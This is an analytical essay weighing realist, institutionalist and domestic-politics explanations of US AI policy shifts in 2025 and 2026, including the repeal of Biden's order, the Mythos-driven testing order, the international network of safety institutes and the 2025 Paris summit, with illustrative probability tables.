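Almost any theory can explain a meeting. Realists can argue that talking takes little commitment and reveals something about the rival. Institutionalists can see the meeting as the start of a regime, and scholars of domestic politics can argue that each leader wants something to show at home. Researchers who count meetings will therefore confirm whichever theory they began with. Only the content of an agreement can distinguish the theories, because it may commit a government to something that one theory predicts the government would refuse.

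The table illustrates this with assumed probabilities. The first three observations have already occurred, and the fourth may occur by the end of 2027.

| Observation | Strict realism | Arms control theory | Institutionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governments hold talks on AI | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| They publish no limit on either side's models by December 2026 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| They announce an incident channel but define nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
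| They define an incident and name the responsible offices | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three theories made a limit on models unlikely within so short a time, so the lack of one is only weak evidence for realism. If a researcher starts with equal confidence in each theory and treats the observations as independent, the first three observations move the probabilities only to 38% for strict realism, 36% for arms control theory and 26% for institutionalism. If the governments then define an incident and name the offices, strict realism falls to 11%, while arms control theory rises to 52% and institutionalism to 37%. If they fail to do so, strict realism rises to 52%, while arms control theory falls to 28% and institutionalism to 20%.

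The promised exchange on testing could help distinguish between the theories in the same way, depending on what the two sides share. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests of whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons can expose information that matters to national security, and that some safety research also makes models more capable. A strict realist should therefore expect the two governments to trade general advice and keep their test results to themselves. If they ran the same dangerous-capability test on their own models and showed each other the scores, that would be hard for strict realism to explain. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and research on verification better suited to cooperation between rivals, because the risks are lower. Those lower risks would also make an agreement in these areas easier to reach, but weaker evidence against realism.

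## Why United States policy turned in 2025 and partly turned back in 2026

Two American presidents have discussed AI risk with Xi, but they started from nearly opposite positions on governing AI at home. Biden required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump cancelled that requirement on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, but in June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to show such models to the government early. Only the 2025 turn came with a change of government, so comparing the two helps separate explanations that are hard to tell apart in most events.

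### January 2025 as a natural experiment

The inauguration comes fairly close to a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control changes one possible cause of an outcome and leaves the others roughly as they were. Within a day the United States had a new president, ruling party and set of advisers, but the same laboratories, chips and main rival. The balance of computing power does not shift in a week. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites an estimate that even in 2026 Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States.

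Relative-gains realism predicts continuity in United States policy, because the country's position against its rival had barely changed, while domestic-politics theory predicts a break. It is less clear what hegemonic stability theory predicts, because American ability to lead had not changed and the theory does not explain why willingness to lead would.

The election also had little to do with AI. Fortune (2024) reported in July 2024 that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. If a scare about AI had decided the election, that scare could have caused both the new government and the new policy.

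### What changed and what both administrations shared

The table compares the two administrations on four policies.

| Policy | Under Biden | Under Trump in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on powerful models | Compulsory under the 2023 order | Repealed on the first day | Break |
| Government testing of models | Voluntary | Voluntary, by the same body under a new name | Mostly continuity |
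| International safety diplomacy | A stated aim | Absent from the new AI order; refusal to sign in Paris | Break |
| Leading the world in AI | A stated aim | A stated aim | Continuity |

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Developers of models above the 10²⁶ threshold had to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Three days after the repeal, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It required agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with "America's global AI dominance".

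Government testing of AI models largely survived the change of administration. A Biden memorandum, reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that volunteered their models. According to FedScoop, the institute had 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Under Trump, the institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk reports that it kept its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. The plan that Trump published in July 2025 includes evaluations and national security assessments among its priorities, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

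The texts differ sharply on diplomacy. In his order, Biden promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors", and he made international AI governance one of the three objectives of his memorandum. Trump's January order does not mention working with other countries.

The aim of leading in AI hardly changed from Biden to Trump. Biden's memorandum warned that the United States risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it acted too slowly. It defined leadership more broadly than Trump's order, including influence over global norms as well as technological superiority. But much of Biden's policy was already about competition, so 2025 was not simply a switch from safety to competition.

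These four policies support realism more than a count of two breaks and two continuities suggests. The aim of leading in AI is the policy closest to the theory's subject, and it continued. Realism has little bearing on whether American companies should file reports with their own government, so the repeal of that requirement is only weak evidence against it. Safety diplomacy is the fairest test of the four because it concerns how far to work with other states, including a rival.

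### Flaws in the experiment

Trump had pledged to repeal Biden's AI order well before DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day he took office, which rules out a realist argument that China's progress, and not the election, caused the repeal. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him promising at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel the order "on Day One", and the Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024. Meyer (2025) describes the administration as apparently blindsided by DeepSeek on 27 January, a week after the repeal, when American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. According to Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025), Trump called the model a "wake-up call" but also thought a cheaper Chinese method could be "a positive", an odd reaction for a leader who cares mainly about relative gains.

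The timing does not rule out other explanations for the change in diplomacy. The United States refused to sign in Paris two weeks after the market fell, so DeepSeek could have influenced the decision. So could the $500 billion private infrastructure programme that Trump had announced in January, which gave the administration a further reason to present AI as a race. The refusal is the best test of realism on the list, but it also has the most competing explanations. Britain also declined to sign, and dropped "safety" from its institute's name that month, although it had the same government as in the previous autumn. Either Britain was following Washington, or something other than the American election influenced both countries.

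Trump's arrival changed the ruling party, the advisers and the donors all at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The AI order was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded on the same day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The statement of purpose in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) opens with diversity programmes and the border. Perhaps Trump repealed the AI order mostly because it was Biden's.

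Lobbying by the venture capitalists Ben Horowitz and Marc Andreessen may have strengthened Trump's commitment, but there is no sign that it caused that commitment. Horowitz said he and Andreessen, his partner, had discussed the AI proposals with Trump at a dinner, and Andreessen objected to scrutiny based on computing power. But they endorsed Trump only about seven months after the rally in Iowa.

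Finally, everybody could see the change coming, which weakens it as a natural experiment because people who expect an event adjust beforehand and distort the "before" measurement. Companies that expected the repeal had less reason to build compliance systems. Officials who feared it had reason to hurry, and Biden issued his memorandum twelve days before the election. A comparison that begins in January 2025 may therefore exaggerate the break. An earlier baseline would fix this, and three of the four policies have one, since the 2023 order, its language on diplomacy and its claim to leadership all predate Trump's pledge.

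For a rough estimate, suppose the two breaks together had a probability of 0.8 under domestic-politics theory and 0.2 under realism, and the two continuities together had probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The likelihood ratios are 4 and about 0.56, and their product is 2.2. This raises the probability of domestic-politics theory against realism from 50% to 69%, a much smaller gain than the dramatic first day would suggest.

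### The cyber alarm of 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave it only to the government and a small group of technology companies and banks, so that they could repair their systems first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and by Britain's institute.

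Biden's order had named this danger in October 2023, but the first working example came in 2026. The order's definition of a risky model included one capable of "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and it required companies to report what their own tests found about that capability.

By early May the White House was considering an order on testing models before release. The options ranged from a formal government review to early access without the power to block a release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). David Sacks,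 who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in late March, had called that morning to object. Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also spoken to Trump.

Trump signed a revised order twelve days later. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the scheme covers. Developers of those models may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that earlier drafts had set 90 days. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. It imposes no duty to report, so it is closer to the voluntary testing in Biden's 2024 memorandum than to his 2023 order.

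The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced Biden's memorandum on 5 June. It directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and to ensure, by contract if necessary, that no supplier can switch off or alter a system they depend on. It keeps testing but drops Biden's objective of international governance, so by June 2026 the United States had reversed its 2025 shift on testing but not on diplomacy. The memorandum's main provision on allies is a strategy for sharing findings about threats from foreign AI.

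A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further than the government's own order. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered Mythos and Fable, the version Anthropic had already released to the public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), no foreign person anywhere could use either model without a licence, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for all customers (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, once Anthropic had agreed to security commitments (The Next Web, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

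Allies lost access too. The European Commission had only recently obtained Anthropic's latest models. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) quotes a critic who called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose, because allies needed the models for their own cyber defence. In Keohane's terms, this was discord between governments. The bargain that ended it was cooperation, but it was between a government and a company and was made under threat.

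### Shock, coalition or company interest

Trump repealed the 2023 order and signed the 2026 one with no election in between, and China did not overtake the United States in AI during that time. Neither a new president nor a Chinese lead therefore explains why policy partly turned back. Three other explanations remain.

A security shock fits the timing and content of the 2026 change. Officials who had shown little interest in testing rules were drafting some within weeks of Mythos. The June order deals almost entirely with hacking and never mentions biological weapons, which Biden's order had listed first among the dangers. If the administration had adopted Biden's view, it would probably have copied more of his list. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) complicates this explanation by citing a source who says that a testing framework was being developed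 before Mythos. But that framework covered only models that government bodies use, a narrower matter than public release.

The Mythos shock cannot explain the order's path from draft to signature, because the model was equally dangerous on 20 May, when the White House was inviting guests to the signing, on 21 May, when Trump cancelled it, and on 2 June, when he signed the order.

A shifting coalition might explain more of this. Sacks, the strongest opponent of regulation, had left his post, and Treasury Secretary Bessent led a faction that wanted the order. Just before the planned signing ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked for mandatory tests in a letter. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favoured testing before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, commissioned it. This explanation has two weaknesses.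 Sacks stopped the signing from outside the government, so he had kept much of his influence, and Bannon's letter arrived after officials had drafted the order. The letter may have helped to revive the order after 21 May, but no published account shows this.

Company interest best explains the order's terms. Sacks feared that voluntary vetting would harden into a licensing system and slow releases, and the signed order cut the waiting period by two-thirds. But the companies disagreed about the draft. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it, while Musk opposed it sixteen days after his company xAI had signed a testing agreement. If company interest can explain both of xAI's positions, it has the same problem as a realist explanation that adjusts *k* after every chip decision. Company interest also does not explain the June letter well, because the letter took a leading American company's best products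 off the market. Rivals might have welcomed that, but *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The explanations can combine, so the table includes a fourth hypothesis in which the shock put testing on the agenda and company lobbying determined the terms. Each probability is an assumption that takes the rows above it as given.

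| Observation | Shock alone | Coalition alone | Companies alone | Shock and companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials draft a cyber testing order soon after Mythos | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Trump cancels the signing after the calls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| He signs a weaker version within two weeks | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Commerce suspends a released model | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability afterwards, from an equal start | 22% | 7% | 3% | 68% |

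The combined hypothesis has an unfair advantage because it is easy to construct after seeing the events. If its initial probability is half that of each other hypothesis, its final probability is still about 52%.

The events of 2026 support domestic-politics theory less than those of 2025 do. The theory explains who delayed and diluted the order, but the push for an order came from a new technical fact, and the theory does not predict such facts. Realism gets some support from Trump's public reason for cancelling, which was that "we're leading China" and he did not want to endanger the lead. A realist would expect a president to say this, but it was also Sacks's argument on behalf of the industry, and the American lead was no safer twelve days later. If the delay and the weaker order had a probability of 0.3 under domestic-politics theory and 0.2 under realism, the likelihood ratio is 1.5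 in favor of domestic-politics theory. Combined with the result for 2025, this puts the probability of domestic-politics theory at 77%.

The evidence gives institutionalism very little support, because Washington saw a common danger but acted mostly alone. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) says that the White House modelled its plan on Britain's approach, which slightly supports the theory because it suggests that one government learned from another's institution. The evidence is close to neutral for hegemonic stability theory, which allows for a fall in American willingness but does not explain it.

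Rivalry between departments may also have influenced policy. Kahn describes a struggle between Commerce and the intelligence agencies over who would test models. The June order gave the central decision to the NSA and left Commerce with a consulting role. Ten days later, Commerce used export controls, a power it already held, to stop a model. The order had given agencies until 1 August to set up their process, so nothing else was ready. That may fully explain why Commerce used export controls, or it may have wanted to show that it still mattered.

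### The records that would settle it

The papers of Trump's transition team should show who put Biden's AI order on the list of 78 actions to repeal. If the team found it in a general search for Biden's signature policies, partisanship explains the repeal. Notes from meetings where investors asked for the repeal of this particular order would point to lobbying.

The dated drafts are the most useful documents for explaining the June order. If a draft from before Mythos already sought access to unreleased models, that would mean the shock only sped up a change already under way, and the coalition explanation would become plausible again. The drafts between 21 May and 2 June, and the comments attached to them, would show whether anyone outside the companies and those close to them wanted the waiting period cut to 30 days. Notes of the phone calls would show whether Trump heard mainly about China,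 company costs or how a future president might use the powers.

The Commerce letter matters most for realism. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted in June that the government had not disclosed it. If the file behind the letter assesses what China would gain from the models, relative-gains realism would deserve credit for explaining the strongest federal action of the year. The settlement suggests otherwise. According to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), Commerce let Anthropic restore access worldwide in return for security commitments, which makes more sense if officials feared hackers than if they feared foreign progress itself. The text of those commitments would be a good check, because measures against misuse by anyone would look quite different from measures against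 copying by Chinese laboratories. The classified annex to the national security memorandum, due by 3 September, would also be a good check if it ranks the threats the administration had in mind.

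## What happened to safety institutes when American support changed

When Trump took office in January 2025, the United States was chairing a two-month-old international network of safety institutes. His administration had little interest in safety diplomacy, so the network's fate helps to test two theories. Hegemonic stability theory implies that the network would decay without American support, while Keohane's institutionalism implies that the other members would keep it going because that is easier than building a new one later. This is a fairly hard case for Keohane, since two months is not long to build the contacts and habits that make an institution worth keeping.

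### What the members promised

The plan for the network dates from the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) says the signatories' joint work "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members of the network in their own right, while Kenya joined without having signed. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

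The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), adopted that November in San Francisco, covers research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. It qualifies all four commitments with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member could break commitments worded this way, so evidence of cooperation has to come from what the institutes did. The network also has no power over companies. Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a network of institutes should be able to pause the development of dangerous models, but governments have not given this network that power.

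Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the launch for research on AI-generated content, such as faked images. The *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, puts the American share at $3.8 million, a little over half of what governments promised for the first year. The money was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. But the pledges were for research projects, so losing one would not have stopped the institutes from working together.

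### Three joint tests, then none

The network's most substantial work has been three exercises in which several institutes tested the same AI models.

| Published | Models tested | Leaders | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader; ran a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the language part | Singapore and Japan on languages, Britain on hacking | Comments on the hacking analysis |
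| July 2025 | Two models working as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools | Singapore on data leaks and fraud, Britain on hacking | None |

The institutes were mainly testing their own methods. In the first exercise, they found that small differences in procedure could change a model's score. In the second, Singapore tested the models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and both an AI system and human reviewers scored the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI system and the reviewers disagreed more than 5% of the time in six of the languages, and 18.9% of the time in Japanese. In the third exercise, the disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on which model scored the answers. This matters because institutes are tempted to let AI systems score tests that people have no time to read.

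These exercises count as cooperation even on the strict definition, because they changed what somebody tested. Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them on its own platform. Neither seems likely to have done this alone. The cooperation was not very deep, though. Anyone can download the models used in the first exercise and in the language part of the second, so no government had to share privileged access to them.

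The American role shrank quickly, but the second exercise is poor evidence that Trump caused this. It was published three weeks after his inauguration, so the institutes had probably done much of the work while Biden was president. The record of American involvement in the exercise is also thin. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list the United States as a participant. Adan and colleagues credit the United States with some input but rate the evidence for that as low.

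The third exercise is a better test. The network's other nine members completed it, their most ambitious exercise, without the United States and apparently without a settled chair for most of its duration. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the report on the exercise, names all nine. Slides by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, schedule the exercise for April to July 2025 and list the network's chair as undecided from the February summit in Paris until July.

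Britain became the network's coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which still lists the United States as a member. After a meeting in San Diego, the members published eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should state their aims in advance and report the uncertainty in their results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists five questions the members had not settled, such as how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous abilities. The Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have since published papers on three of the five.

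In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, which is for outside organisations that test models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as building on existing guidance, above all a NIST publication, so the network was still using American technical work after American leadership had ended.

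But after three joint tests in eight months, Adan and colleagues found no new one in the fifteen months to October 2026. Guidance takes less work to produce than a joint test and commits the members to less. American withdrawal alone doesn't explain the timing, because the members completed a test while the United States was absent and published none after Britain took charge. Perhaps the third exercise continued work from 2024, or perhaps the members decided that they needed to agree on methods before testing again.

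### New names and old functions

Four name changes make the record look more dramatic than it was. Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

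Observers disagreed about what changed when the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025. Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing. Comparing the institute's work before and after the change can show which reading is right. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that it would keep writing guidance and testing models, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI. After the renaming, the number of companies with testing agreements rose from two to five, which expanded the institute's formal access to models.

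The 2026 renaming changed the centre's stated role even less. NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. NIST's current web page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses nearly the same sentence, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The centre's main troubles began in spring 2026, between the two renamings. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) adds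 that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, an arrangement that critics fear will politicise their findings. A researcher who tracked only the centre's name would date the break to June 2025 and miss most of these events.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, but this doesn't show whether Washington spends less on it than before. The lack of publications doesn't prove that testing has stopped, because some of the centre's work may have become secret, like the tests that the June 2026 order relies on. Secret results are of little use to the other members, however, unless someone shares them.

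In this test, the American centre's decline should count as part of the cause, because it measures how far American support fell. The network's output shows what followed. Counting the centre's troubles as proof that international cooperation decayed would use the same evidence twice.

### The Hiroshima process

The G7's Hiroshima process is a second, weaker case. It began in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. A reporting framework added later lets companies describe how they follow its voluntary code of conduct. According to Tanner and colleagues, the framework was updated in May 2026, around the time of a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. At Évian in June, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, none of which mentioned the process.

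Institutionalism explains the update quite well, because officials often maintain a process after their leaders have moved on. The leaders' failure to mention the process at Évian looks more like decay. But Japan started the process and France set the agenda at Évian, so the omission is hard to blame on American withdrawal. Leaders also leave many technical programmes that are working well out of their declarations. Counting the companies that file reports before and after the update, and checking whether they disclose anything they had not already published, would be more informative.

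### Did the United States only change what it led?

A defender of hegemonic stability theory can reply that the United States kept leading, but in a different field. The State Department's supply-chain partnership, Pax Silica, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union were among the newest, and Taiwan endorsed the partnership's principles separately. The United States and 34 other nations also signed a statement at the summit supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

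In July the State Department also offered funding for this work, inviting bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million. The money was originally set aside for technology security under the CHIPS Act. Tanner and colleagues describe a planned system for certifying where chips and minerals come from and moving them through customs faster. It would start with a trial in Panama. One $50 million project would cost as much as the American testing centre does in five years.

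This reply is right about American priorities, but the prediction still fails. Kindleberger's stabiliser supplied something every country could benefit from. Pax Silica is closer to a club, and states that can exclude outsiders from the benefits have less need of a hegemon to pay for everyone. If American leadership in any field can satisfy the theory, the theory will almost never fail, because a superpower is always leading in some field. The theory therefore has to be applied to each field separately, and it predicted decay in AI safety.

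The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, so its signatures are weak evidence of cooperation on supply chains, just as signatures were weak evidence of cooperation at Bletchley. A change in how cargo moves through Panama's ports would be stronger evidence. States do not seem to be choosing between Pax Silica and the testing network, since the European Union has joined Pax Silica and remains a member of the network.

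### Which prediction did better

Institutionalism did somewhat better. The table shows how a researcher might weigh the evidence on the network. The probabilities are assumptions, and those in each row are conditional on the rows above it.

| Observation | Hegemonic stability theory | Institutionalism | Ratio in favour of institutionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members complete a joint test without the United States in 2025 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2 |
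| The network still meets and issues guidance in 2026 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| No further joint test appears by October 2026 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Starting from even odds, the first two rows raise the probability of institutionalism to 76%, and the third lowers it to 62%. Most of the apparent support for institutionalism therefore comes from the network's survival. Keeping the network going cost little because Singapore and Britain already had staff and testing software, and the few meetings took place alongside scientific conferences. Hegemonic stability theory is most plausible for things that are too expensive for middle-sized states to provide, and the network has never been that expensive. An institution can also exist for years with a website, a coordinator and an annual meeting without changing what its members do.

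Measuring the network's output and funding would make the test more demanding. Output is easier to measure, provided researchers count joint tests separately from meetings and blog posts. Counting what each institute spends on shared work, including staff time, would show whether others replaced the American contribution or the total shrank. Total budgets are a poor substitute, because most of the British institute's spending may be unrelated to the network.

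Access to models probably matters most, and the other members still depend on the United States for it because most of the leading companies are American. The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models cut off the European Commission too, and its membership in the network did not entitle it to an exception. Hegemonic stability theory therefore explains access to models better than it explains the network's meetings. A fourth joint test would be much better evidence for institutionalism than another year of the network's survival if it covered an unreleased model and all the members received the results.

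## Why the 2025 Paris summit moved away from frontier risk

The AI summits also continued under a new American president, but with a different subject. At Bletchley in November 2023, governments discussed disasters that the most capable models might cause. In Paris fifteen months later, they mostly discussed jobs, culture, energy and access to AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. France had chosen the direction of the new agenda by the summer of 2024, while Biden was still president, so Trump, who took office three weeks before the Paris summit, was not responsible for all of the change.

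### What changed between Bletchley and Paris

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit |
| Agenda | Mainly frontier safety | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Public-interest AI, work, culture, trust, global governance |
| Countries | 28 signed, plus the EU | About 30 governments took part | About 90 invited |
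| Did China sign? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the United States and Britain sign? | Yes | Yes | No |

The move away from frontier risk started before the Paris summit. At Bletchley, governments acknowledged "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford et al.) describes this as a first for such a coalition. The Seoul Declaration then put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). The French hosts also took "safety" out of the Paris summit's name, according to Pouget's *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024).

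France and India co-chaired the Paris summit. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) commends the two earlier summits for their work on safety. For the future, however, the signatories promise only to keep addressing risks to information integrity and to continue working on transparency. The statement omits Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm. Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable.

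Safety became part of the track on trust. Campus France's *A summit to act on Artificial Intelligence* lists the track's topics as information manipulation, cybersecurity, standards for measuring risk, and the higher risks that could come from "uncontrolled use of AI". In January 2025, Dennis and colleagues still considered safety a core component of the summit. After the summit, DGA Group judged in *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that the organisers had relegated safety to side events. The two assessments are compatible, since a subject can stay on the programme and still get little attention from the leaders who attend.

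The guests changed too. The French Foreign Ministry counted 28 heads of state and government and 468 company leaders. Chesterman writes that many attendees found the summit closer to a trade show for AI than a forum on managing it.

### Who signed, and why two governments did not

The French presidency's copy of the statement lists 58 states and 15 other bodies as signatories, while HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. Anyone coding the summit should therefore give the date of the list and say whether the count includes organisations. The signatories include China, Australia, Singapore, the Vatican, the European Union and the African Union Commission.

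Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for declining to sign the declaration. Vice-President JD Vance sharply criticised European regulation at the summit, which suggests an objection to the text's general direction. The prime minister's spokesperson explained Britain's refusal by saying that the country signed only what was in its national interest and was joining other initiatives at the summit. The British government added that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

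These objections were nearly opposite. Vance thought governments were regulating AI too much, while Britain complained that the text did too little. Britain may have wanted a respectable reason for siding with Washington, but a researcher who codes both refusals as "rejected AI safety" will record the opposite of Britain's stated position.

### Five explanations

The new American administration is the most obvious possible explanation for the shift. The Bletchley summit had strong support from Washington, and without that support the Paris organisers might have dropped a subject that Trump disliked.

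French industrial interests are a second possible explanation. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was worth $2 billion in 2024 and published models for others to build on. Pouget describes an influential report by a government-appointed commission that largely dismissed the risks of frontier AI as hype. The commission suggested that talk of these risks helped justify barriers to entry that would protect the dominant American companies. Biden's 2023 order required American cloud providers to report foreigners who trained powerful models on their machines, and the commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign development and help American companies spy on it. France had also nearly blocked the European Union's AI Act while trying to weaken its rules on powerful models.

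The summit's broader membership might have widened the agenda, above all to include poorer states' demand for access to AI. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 might have persuaded governments to treat AI as a race. Or perhaps a focus on frontier risk never had much support, and many governments signed the Bletchley Declaration because it required nothing of them.

All five theories can explain why the summit neglected frontier risk and ended without American or British signatures, but they make different predictions about when France would have made its choices.

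### When France chose the five workstreams

France does not seem to have published its decision to move the summit away from frontier risk, but other documents narrow down the date. In a note to the other EU governments, the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), France wrote that groups had been preparing proposals on all five tracks "since June". The note is dated 26 November 2024, three weeks after the American election, so it does not settle whether the decision came before the vote. France may have made its planning look tidier in retrospect, as governments sometimes do.

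Evidence from before the American election is better. In an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July, Anne Bouverot, President Macron's envoy for the summit, described tracks on public-interest AI, the future of work and technical testing, along with a weekend of events on AI and creative work. The organisers had dropped "safety" from the name partly because they thought the word made people concentrate on risks. They also wanted to review companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones. Bouverot also said that nobody knew how the election would turn out.

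Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that their working group on global governance, which included 29 states, had met for seven months. Counting back from February 2025, it must have started around July 2024.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the only known document dated before the election that lists all five tracks. Its cover is dated September 2024, but it appeared online only in July 2025, so Belfield could have revised it in between. However, it lists Germany and Italy among the members of the network of safety institutes and leaves out Kenya. That matches the plan from Seoul but not the network that met in San Francisco in November 2024, so Belfield probably did not update the passage after the election. This evidence is modest, but it is consistent with all the other evidence.

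Outsiders had noticed the new direction too. Pouget wrote on 24 July that France had "deprioritized" frontier risks, and Csernatoni (2024) observed in *The AI Governance Arms Race* on 7 October that the summit's organisers had played down safety in favour of economic growth. France had therefore settled the direction by July and probably all five tracks by September, before Trump's election on 5 November.

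France probably did not change the agenda because it expected Trump to win. He had been promising to repeal Biden's AI order since December 2023, but a host trying to please him would hardly have chosen inclusion, sustainability and global governance as its themes. In March 2024, the French AI Commission, which Bouverot co-chaired, had proposed a World AI Organization and a fund for public-interest AI. The Paris agenda was much closer to those proposals than to anything Trump wanted.

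### Testing the other four explanations

Like Trump, DeepSeek came too late to explain the agenda, since it released its R1 model only three weeks before the summit. It did, however, give French officials a new argument for the open-source strategy France had already adopted. At a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025), Bouverot cited DeepSeek as evidence that open-source development gave newcomers a cheaper and more agile way to compete.

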